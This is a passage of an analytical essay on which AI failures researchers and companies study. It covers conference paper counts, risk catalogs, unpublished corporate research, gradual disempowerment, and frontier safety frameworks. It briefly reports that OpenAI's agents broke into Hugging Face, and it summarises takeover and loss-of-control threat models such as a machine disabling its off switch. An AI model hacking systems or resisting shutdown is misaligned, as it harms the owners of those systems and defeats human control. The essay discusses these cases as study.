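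The data have some large gaps. They omit the full version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, and they exclude system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model. Strauss and colleagues work for the AI Disclosures Project, and their main recommendation is that companies disclose more. This may have influenced how severely they described a modest difference, though it is no reason to reject their counts.

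### What conferences accept

*Whose Safety?*, which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro published in November 2026, covers many more papers. Silva did most of the work during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Oduro works at the research institute Data & Society. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. One model labeled each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second checked the 8,374 ethics and safety candidates more closely and confirmed 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

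The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). The number of ethics papers grew only slightly faster than the conferences' total and reached 6.0 per cent in 2025, the year safety overtook ethics.

Silva and Oduro also recorded what each paper used as method and evidence. A paper could use several kinds, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent:

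| Method or evidence | Safety papers (%) | Ethics papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8 | 68.5 |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6 | 2.2 |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4 | 3.5 |
| Studies of people | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Deployed systems | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Audits | 0.4 | 4.9 |

Safety researchers at these conferences almost always measure a model with an automatic score, and they study people in about one paper in a hundred. Ethics researchers study people more often, but still in only about one paper in ten.

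Few papers address the catastrophes cited to argue for AI safety research, either. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 on control and 1 on biological risk. These 28 papers make up 1.3 per cent of the safety total. They found 19 papers on multi-agent safety. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training together account for 72 per cent of the safety total.

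The count of 28 is probably too low. Each paper has only one main topic in the data, so a paper about attacking a model to extract instructions for a weapon may count as red-teaming. An interpretability paper may be intended to help catch deceptive models without having deception as its main topic. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, preprints and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for a dangerous capability might well appear. But even if the true count were five times as high, it would be under 7 per cent of safety papers.

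They also found that only 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts. The coding rules partly explain this gap, because a mention of catastrophic risk, such as human extinction, did not count as harm to people unless the abstract also named some other harm.

### The argument about whose harm counts

Silva and Oduro collected these figures to test a theory based on the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. They argue that AI safety does the same when its researchers and institutions decide which harms are catastrophes and which are merely bias. They predicted that research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety research is growing, that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models,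 and that authors would describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem. They also stated what would contradict each prediction.

All three expectations held. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none name Black communities. This is partly because the definitions put most research on social bias in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and add measures that do not depend on how a paper was classified. For example, they examined the wording of all 254 papers in which race was an important topic and found that only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

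A few of these papers found that safety methods themselves harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The methods were filters for toxic language and, in one case, alignment training. A filter that removes harmless speech because of the speaker's dialect is not doing what its designers intended, which would normally make it a safety problem. But the papers framed the work as ethics, so safety researchers who read mainly their own literature could easily have missed it.

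The counts fit Wynter's theory, but they also fit more ordinary explanations. Computer scientists seldom learn to run interviews or audits, and safety researchers may leave race out because ethics researchers already study it. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their data don't measure severity, so the counts can't establish this.

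The theory also doesn't easily explain why only 28 papers cover catastrophic topics. If safety researchers chose topics according to their idea of catastrophe, we would expect many more, and Silva and Oduro themselves call the low number surprising.

### How the definition changes the result

Any count of safety papers depends on how the researchers define safety. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow sense found in AI companies' policies, which covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. They classed work on the reliability of ordinary models separately. Roytburg and Miller, who measured how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together, had used a broader sense that included robustness and methods for explaining a model's decisions.

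Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets. The two classifications largely agree on ethics, since 81.1 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics are also ethics in the later count. Safety is very different. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro classified

- 27.3 per cent as safety,
- 31.0 per cent as reliability,
- 32.1 per cent as general machine learning, and
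- 9.6 per cent as ethics.

Some of the general papers used safety words in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. The ratio of safety papers to ethics papers also depends on how each is defined. In overlapping sets of conferences over the same years, Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of the two, while Silva and Oduro found about half as many safety papers as ethics papers.

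Some definitions change emphasis partway through. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which first describes the field as concerned with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then says it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Depending on which sentence a reader relies on, a study of biased hiring software may or may not seem to belong to the field.

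*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, defined AI safety broadly and found work on a wide range of risks at every stage of a system's life. The review concludes that this range challenges the common view of AI safety as mainly an effort to prevent existential catastrophe. Silva and Oduro used a much narrower definition and still found few papers directly about catastrophe. So by either definition, the peer-reviewed literature is less about catastrophe than the field's public arguments are, though neither study properly covered technical reports or online forums.

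### What developers and researchers list, and what goes wrong

Counts of papers show which topics are common, but not whether those topics match the harm that AI causes. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, made that comparison with three sources. For developers, they used model cards, the short descriptions that people post alongside models on Hugging Face. For researchers, they used the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks drawn from 43 published frameworks. For actual harm, they used the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents in January 2025, compiled from news reports. A language model sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories:

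| Kind of risk | Developers' model cards (%) | Researchers' lists (%) | Recorded incidents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44 | about 40, including technical failures | 27 |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37 | counted in the row above | 24 |
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2 | 18 | 4 |
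| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |

Malicious use is more than five times as common among incidents as in model cards. Most of the malicious incidents involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which make up 15 per cent of all incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning that Rao and colleagues quote from a model card is that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which gives little idea of who might get hurt or how.

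Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. The conclusion is convincing for developers on malicious use, but the other gaps are much smaller. Malicious use makes up 17 per cent of researchers' entries and 22 per cent of incidents, and developers' share for misinformation is only three points below its share of incidents. Developers also deserve some credit for covering the top two rows, discrimination and technical failure, which account for just over half of the recorded harm.

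Most developers wrote nothing about risk. Of 461,181 model cards, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for information in place. Many other developers copied the text from an earlier model's card. Rao and colleagues included the copies in this comparison, so the developers' column gives extra weight to what the developers of popular models wrote. The column also contains little evidence about staff at the largest companies, whose internal records are not on Hugging Face.

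The researchers' column measures how often frameworks include a risk, not how much research it receives. Including a risk may take one sentence, so researchers can list social and economic harm often and still write few papers about it.

The incident column is also skewed, because journalists report sudden and unusual events and seldom cover slow harms. A deepfake scam has a date, a victim and usually a culprit, but an office whose staff gradually lose the habit of checking a program's answers has none of these. Researchers list social and economic harm more than four times as often as it appears among incidents, possibly because they are aware of harms that reporters miss. The database also ignores severity, so a death and an embarrassing search result each count as one incident.

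All the data predate 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for less than 1 per cent of the recorded incidents and less than 1 per cent of the risks that developers named. Anyone who set research priorities using the January 2025 incident record would have given that failure almost no attention.

Developers' attention changes with the technology. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of model-card risks about malicious use rose fourfold, and the share about privacy and security rose sixfold. Rao and colleagues connect this with the spread of models that handle images as well as text. The rival explanation, that people study what the evidence warrants, fits this change fairly well, although 4 per cent is still far below the level in the incident record.

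### Why failures with a score attract papers

A field's standards of evidence can decide which failures it studies, even if nobody intends that. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences usually want to see a new method beat older ones, which requires a score that can be compared across papers. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, provides that score. A student can run one on a freely available model in a few days, whereas a study of how people use a chatbot over six months needs volunteers and ethical approval, and takes most of a year.

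The advantage of having a benchmark grows over time. Once a few papers report a score on it, later authors have to report one too, and the failure it measures becomes an established topic with a record of progress. The first person to study a failure without a benchmark has to persuade reviewers both that the problem matters and that the evidence is sound.

As Strauss and colleagues point out, benchmarks can also test only for failures that researchers already know how to measure, because somebody has to label every item in advance. Benchmarks are therefore likely to miss new kinds of misuse and problems that develop over many conversations.

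Silva and Oduro's data provide some evidence that conferences affect the choice of topic. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the biggest machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, for which computer scientists have precise mathematical definitions. Papers at two specialist ethics conferences are spread across governance, participation and accountability, which are much harder to measure. These are all ethics papers, so the split between safety and ethics can't explain the difference. However, authors as well as reviewers could be responsible for it, since people submit their work where they expect it to be accepted.

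Difficulty of scoring doesn't fully explain why papers that test for deception or dangerous knowledge are still rare at these conferences, because researchers can score some of these tests automatically. Researchers may also hold back details that would help someone build a weapon, and companies often publish such tests in their own reports instead.

Changes in the technology also affect what researchers study. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025, 60 per cent were about attacking, constraining or testing them. This shift followed the arrival of chatbots that anyone could attack. The 2020 share is based on only 34 papers, so the size of the change is uncertain.

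### Who can see how people use AI

A researcher who wants to study failures after release needs to know what happens in real conversations, and mostly the companies hold that information. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives a distressed user dangerous encouragement in one conversation out of every 1,000. A university team that runs 500 test conversations has a chance of

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

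of seeing no failure at all. A company that can search a million real conversations of this kind would expect to find about 1,000 failures.

AI companies have the records but also have reasons not to publish what they find, because detailed evidence of bias or manipulation could help someone sue them. University researchers would publish that evidence but can't get it, so outsiders rely on press reports, old collections of chat logs and their own tests of public models. Outsiders still do most of the published work on social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 248 sources of evaluations carried out after a model's release. Outsiders produced 211, developers produced 17, and the other 20 came from companies that tested their own model alongside those of competitors.

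Some companies do study real use. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that looks for patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy, and has published examples of criminals misusing its models. But Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio covered only people who used Anthropic's own app, not businesses that build products on its models. Those businesses may remove or replace the app's safeguards, and there is little published research on how often they do.

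Strauss and colleagues propose that companies open their usage records in stages. Approved academics would get limited samples with privacy protection, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. In return, companies would get some legal protection, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. The research they want is a fair example of undone science, because they specify both the work and its purpose. Companies and regulators would still have to agree on who qualifies for access, and users might object to strangers reading even anonymised conversations about their health.

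### Research that companies do not publish

A count of published papers can't distinguish research that a company kept private from research that nobody started. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for keeping safety research private. A paper on defending a model may help attackers get round the defence, and a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, which a company would rather not share with competitors. Sometimes staff don't want the trouble of writing a paper. Robustness research is especially likely to stay private because publishing it could help attackers, so companies may do more of it than the 10 published papers indicate.

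Companies may also be publishing less than they used to. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. They mention reports that the company was holding back papers for competitive reasons, and add that it had taken on responsibility for Google's Gemini products. But output also fell at Microsoft and three of the universities, so part of the decline may have a more general cause, such as a delay before the newest papers reach the database.

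Companies may also withhold findings because they are commercially embarrassing. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing its economists' negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites anonymous sources who said that the company preferred favourable results, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. If these reports are right, OpenAI's staff had anticipated and studied the harm, but the company was reluctant to publish what they found.

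Similar disputes had arisen at OpenAI before. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that OpenAI was disbanding the team he had led, which worked on readiness for general AI, and moving its staff to other teams. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

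## 2023 to 2026: economic beliefs and rival visions of AI's future

People's economic beliefs partly determine whether they would count mass unemployment as a failure of AI. Those who trust free markets to create new work may see lost jobs as a temporary downside of progress, while others may see them as the start of a catastrophe. Since 2023, four rival visions of AI's future have competed for attention, and their supporters disagree as much about markets and governments as about AI itself.

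| Group | Markets and competition | The state | Failures in view | Failures easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk advocates | Competition drives companies to build dangerous systems | Governments should be able to halt development together | A superhuman system that nobody can control | Harm from ordinary systems that work as intended; abuse of the power to enforce a halt |
| Accelerationists | Free markets correct mistakes and spread the gains | Planning and restriction slow growth and cost lives | Useful AI that arrives late or never | Harm to people who are not customers; harm that competition causes |
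| Critical AI scholars | Market demand mostly serves the powerful | Regulation is necessary, but institutions often reproduce inequality | Discrimination, surveillance, exploited workers, concentrated power | Dangers that arise only if AI becomes very capable |
| "Normal technology" researchers | Organisations take time to adopt AI, whatever it can do | Public institutions need reform so that society can adapt | Poor adoption, outdated rules, weak defences | Damage that happens faster than institutions can respond |

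### Competition as danger and as cure

In its 2025 statement *The Problem*, MIRI traced the danger of AI to commercial incentives. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote its argument that the leading companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals because such systems are economically useful. MIRI sees an arms race that companies will not leave on their own, and wants governments to agree on an international "off switch" for the most advanced AI.

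MIRI thinks markets matter mainly because they produce the dangerous machine, and that the machine's goals cause the catastrophe. It therefore gives little attention to a biased hiring program that does what its buyer wants. It also gives little attention to the risk that an authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would abuse its power, because almost any abuse looks minor compared with extinction.

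Accelerationists think that faster technological and market growth is good and that restraint is the main danger. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). Much of his case comes from economics. He borrows Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, so a central planner never has enough of it. He cites William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of its value, with the rest going to everyone else. He also says that comparative advantage, David Ricardo's theory of trade, guarantees high employment whatever machines can do.

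The manifesto points out a failure that the other groups tend to neglect. If AI could find a cure this year and regulators delay it until next year, people will die in the meantime. Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder", but offers no way to weigh them against deaths that moving too fast might cause.

Andreessen relies on customers to correct mistakes, because a seller that loses its buyers must improve or close. This works for a chatbot that annoys its subscribers, but it works badly for the COMPAS risk scores, because the court system is the customer and the defendant suffers from a wrong score. Nordhaus's estimate doesn't address this problem, since a large total benefit is compatible with serious harm to a few people.

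Comparative advantage also guarantees less than Andreessen suggests. Ricardo's theory shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time. It doesn't guarantee the weaker one any particular income. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a clerk's work with $2 of computing time. Employers then have no reason to pay the clerk more than $2 an hour for that work. If computing is scarce, its price rises and the clerk's possible wage rises with it. If computing becomes very cheap, the clerk may have a job but not earn enough to buy food. Andreessen rejects one obvious remedy, a universal basic income, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

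According to VentureBeat, the manifesto's list of enemies includes "trust and safety", the term technology companies use for the teams that deal with abuse and harmful content. Such hostility can affect research by changing what ambitious young people want to work on. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews researchers at leading AI companies off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that accelerationists had turned "doomer" into an insult for people who want to slow or regulate AI. Sun thinks the label keeps some young people out of careful work on AI. She says technical safety research suffers less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of the danger.

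### Critical scholars and "normal technology"

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, wants communities rather than markets to set the direction of research. In its *Research Philosophy* (2022), DAIR says that study participants should be paid for their labour and that declining to build a harmful system can be the right choice.

Some critical scholars object to a particular goal for AI rather than to markets as such. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticise the pursuit of autonomous AI that outperforms people in more and more fields. They argue that this pursuit tends to concentrate power and resources in "an engineering elite", and they prefer systems that help people create and cooperate.

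People who look for abuses of power will notice discrimination, surveillance and badly paid labour. They may be less prepared for dangers that depend on very capable AI if they doubt that such AI will exist. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) accuses the political left of treating AI as something to hate, mock and ignore. But the political left only partly overlaps with critical AI scholarship, and the accusation doesn't fit Siddarth and colleagues, who consider pursuing autonomous AI dangerous as well as unproductive.

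The fourth group's founding text is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject utopian and dystopian accounts that treat it almost as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Watters (2026) still objected to the word in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education.

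In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They argue that many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and want technology to fit existing professions and rules.

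Medicine illustrates the third position, attending to both. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues treat that delay as a problem to work on and ask whether regulators could make testing faster. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on making each model safe. Their priority is resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and mistakes.

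The bottleneck argument is weakest where an AI system can damage an organisation that never adopted it. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without the company first changing how it worked. Resilience is a sensible answer to such attacks, but someone has to build the defences in time.

Kapoor and colleagues do at least propose a test that could count against their view. Forecasts of explosive progress mostly assume that AI will automate AI research. The group gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers start to accept the papers, human working speed will limit AI progress less, though hospitals and courts may still be slow to change.

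### One remedy each

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR texts on four dimensions: the future society each describes, its view of social order and values, the role it gives science and technology, and how much it leaves to human choice. The texts differ sharply on the first three. MIRI fears extinction, Andreessen wants unlimited growth, and DAIR wants to repair injustice. They also differ on who should act. MIRI looks to governments working together, Andreessen to entrepreneurs, and DAIR to marginalised communities.

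Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. "Deterministic" seems too strong, since MIRI's call for a treaty implies that it believes the outcome can change. But each text does present one kind of remedy as the only one that could work. A reader who accepts that has little reason to ask what might go wrong with the remedy, or to study failures it would not prevent.

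One text per group is a small sample, and Andreessen speaks for himself rather than for an organisation. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say they have not traced how such ideas reach policymakers. They recommend watching what AI systems do, trying out rules on a small scale and revising them as evidence comes in. An existential-risk advocate would reply that some failures leave no second chance. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this objection and point to nuclear regulators, who learn from accidents but also model rare disasters in advance. They leave open whether the comparison holds for AI.

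### The essays by Altman and Amodei

Barkett compared two essays that heads of AI companies published in the autumn of 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times longer and much more cautious in tone. Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both:

- Self-exemption: the writer distances himself from hype, then makes sweeping predictions. Amodei says he is often put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
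- Teleological naturalisation: the writer presents advanced AI as the next stage of history. Altman sums up years of research choices and investment in three words, "deep learning worked".
- Qualified acknowledgment: the writer admits a risk and quickly returns to the benefits. On lost jobs, Altman remarks that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- Implicit indispensability: the writer describes a future that needs his company, without discussing its revenue, investors or competitors.

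The third move bears most directly on which failures people study, because readers may feel that someone has dealt with a risk when the writer has only mentioned it. But the leaders' essays are written for the public, not as research plans, and both companies test for dangers that the essays omit.

Two essays can't support a general claim about AI companies. Barkett chose texts of the same kind from the same few months, which makes them easier to compare but also makes similarities more likely. He had no contrasting case, and argues that no other company is in quite the same position. He also classes Altman's brief admission of risk as the same move as Amodei's four-point explanation of why he usually avoids talking about benefits, and categories that loose will fit many essays. Barkett notes that he studied how the essays work as texts and has no evidence that they persuaded anyone.

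An economist might say that commercial interests explain all of this without a theory of imaginaries. Both companies need capital and want to avoid hostile regulation. Talk of inevitability supports their valuations, and talk of curing disease makes regulators friendlier. Barkett accepts this as a partial explanation but replies that it takes the companies' interests as given. He argues that the essays help create the role of steward of humanity's future, which the companies then have an interest in keeping. If the essays do help create the companies' authority, disclosure rules would leave most of the problem in place, though they might be enough if the essays were only public relations.

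The problem with this reply is that both accounts predict the same essays, so private opinions would be more informative. Sun found that almost every AI researcher she asked had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old, and that the great majority of people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years. Altman had written that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". If people in the industry were more pessimistic in private than in public, that would fit the investor explanation quite well. However, Sun spoke to other people almost two years later, so Altman may simply have meant what he wrote.

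### Assumptions behind existential risk

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic articles for beliefs that writers on existential risk rely on but seldom defend. Many of the articles assume that a machine will become conscious or self-aware once its algorithms are powerful enough, an idea philosophers have disputed for decades. A proponent can answer that the argument for existential risk doesn't need this assumption, since the paperclip machine that disables its off switch only compares how many paperclips it would make with and without the switch.

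Bareis and colleagues also object to inferring general intelligence from success in games and benchmarks. This is a fair criticism of any single benchmark, but it does less to weaken the broader claim that AI keeps getting more capable. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to become more capable, although they reject most forecasts of a sudden takeover.

Bareis and colleagues also criticise numerical estimates of risk. One article in the review suggests that a certain type of AI agent could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesswork look precise and establish authors as experts on the future. A proponent would say that anyone who decides how much to spend on a danger has some probability in mind, and that writing it down lets others challenge it. That justifies giving a rough range, but not a figure of 0.05 per cent,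 which nobody could distinguish from 0.5 per cent on the available evidence.

Most of the articles leave out infrastructure and politics. Proponents can reply that shortages affect when a dangerous system appears, and that someone may still build it eventually. Some of them do consider infrastructure, since MIRI's off switch would need computers that governments can find and shut down. But who owns AI and why they use it also affect what goes wrong. Bareis and colleagues note a few exceptions in their sample, including an article by Leggett, who described capitalism as "a corporate market machine" that already controls people in pursuit of a return on capital. They ran their search in September 2024, and four months later another group of researchers published a full account of how an economy could push people aside.

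### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI system rebels. It starts by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, partly because none of these systems has ever been able to run without people.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of it for over a century. People have money to spend mostly because someone needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, less money goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want.

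Governments have similar reasons to look after citizens, who pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep it going after they are gone. The three changes also reinforce one another. For example, if voters demanded laws to protect human jobs, companies that profit from automation could use their new wealth to lobby against those laws and influence public opinion.

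Competition makes all this hard to resist. In an invented economy, suppose firms that have a person approve every decision account for 90 per cent of output and grow by 10 per cent a year. The remaining firms let AI decide and grow by 20 per cent. After *t* years, the share of output from firms without human approval is

10 × 1.2^*t* / (10 × 1.2^*t* + 90 × 1.1^*t*)

This comes to 49 per cent after 25 years and 90 per cent after 50. No firm has changed its policy, and every AI system may have done exactly what its owner asked. Firms with human approval have grown 117-fold over 50 years, so their owners and staff may be richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues call this milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities.

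The result depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If human approval prevents expensive mistakes, the gap may close, and the shares then stop changing. A law that requires approval in every firm would also close it, though foreign competitors might not have to obey. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters a lot because a long pause would give unions, voters and regulators time to respond.

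Past experience can't settle whether AI will raise wages in the long run. Andreessen cites 300 years of history to argue that technology raises wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before AI can do every job. Wages would rise in the early years in both futures, so early wage data alone couldn't distinguish them.

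Whether relative disempowerment is a failure depends on what a person values. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell. Sun has met influential people in AI who disagree. One told her he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside AI companies, but someone who holds it has no reason to look for ways to prevent relative disempowerment.

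### Why the argument came late

The full argument came late, but most of its parts were older. Wiener had compared corporations to machines in 1950, and Stross called them "slow AIs" in 2017. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier work on technology that replaces workers (2018) and on AI labour too fast and complex for people to oversee (2019). In January 2025 they combined these ideas, added governments and culture, and named the result "gradual disempowerment".

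The rival explanation, that researchers study the problems they have evidence for, accounts for some of the delay. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Few researchers had reason to study an economy without human workers until AI could write, plan and hold a conversation. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that it is hard to notice how much institutions depend on people, because nobody has seen an institution run without them.

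The argument for gradual disempowerment needed no experiment, and existential-risk researchers had been willing since the early 2000s to reason about machines that did not exist. But their main model contained one agent with one goal, so it left out the competition between firms on which gradual disempowerment depends. Accelerationists had their own reason to look elsewhere, because they regarded competition as a safeguard. Critical scholars understood corporate power well, but mostly worried that a few people would gain too much of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens if those few people also lose power, and AI systems end up with it.

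Gradual disempowerment is also hard to test for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional process that involves many agents and has no single defining event. Much of the remedy it proposes concerns how society introduces AI and meets people's basic needs. A company could examine a single model before release, find nothing wrong with it, and still contribute to the problem.

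## 2023 to 2026: how AI companies differ in the dangers they test for

Leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The policies have much the same structure, so the companies' worries are fairly easy to compare.

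### How a framework works

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, the rules on cyberattacks begin with a threat model, such as a lone attacker who uses an AI model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. Staff then set capability thresholds, the points at which a model could make such an attack possible. A model reaches the High threshold if it can, for instance, carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

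OpenAI runs automated tests before release to see whether a model has reached a threshold. The testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, since somebody may later find a way to get more. An internal committee reviews the results, asks for deeper study if they are unclear, and recommends what to do, though the company's leaders can reject its advice.

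If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must tighten security and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If the model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in 2026. In August, the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the threshold, and it paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached it. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds about 20 per cent to the computing they need. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold, but it announced the rewrite only two weeks before it confirmed Astra's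 status.

A danger that isn't on the list goes through none of these steps. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as safe enough to develop and release. Suppose a new model is much better than its predecessor at talking lonely people into cutting off their families. If the company has no threshold for that ability, nobody has to test for it, and the framework gives no reason to delay the release. Both companies may still catch the problem through other policies, since they restrict how people may use their products and watch for abuse after release. Google DeepMind also keeps looking for dangers to add to its list.

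### What twelve companies list

The table follows METR's comparison from December 2025, with one later change at Meta:

| Company | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Cohere | – | Malware | – | – | Illegal discrimination, child sexual exploitation, insecure code |
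| G42 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Self-replication | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | Added by mid-2026 | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advanced autonomy | – |
| Naver | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | – | – | Manipulation, unlawful discrimination |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
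| xAI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |

METR names biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research as the most common threat models, but companies agree much more on the first two. Eleven companies list biological or chemical weapons, and all but Naver list cyberattack or malware, while only six list automated AI research.

A company may still consider a danger marked with a dash. OpenAI, for example, keeps self-replication on its second list, for further research. Some companies have also revised their policies since METR's comparison. Anthropic published version 3.0 in February 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April. It covers the same dangers as before but combines misalignment with automated AI research.

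NVIDIA and Cohere are the only companies that list discrimination. Most of the others treat it as a matter for other policies. METR observes that these two pay more attention to risks in particular uses and don't focus only on catastrophe. Both sell to businesses, and a bank that screens loan applicants with a biased model could break the law. Both specify *unlawful* discrimination, so they probably list it more because of their customers' legal risks than because of any special closeness to AI ethics research.

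Naver and xAI list loss of control by name. Several other companies cover part of the same danger under names such as misalignment or autonomy, so the difference is partly in terminology.

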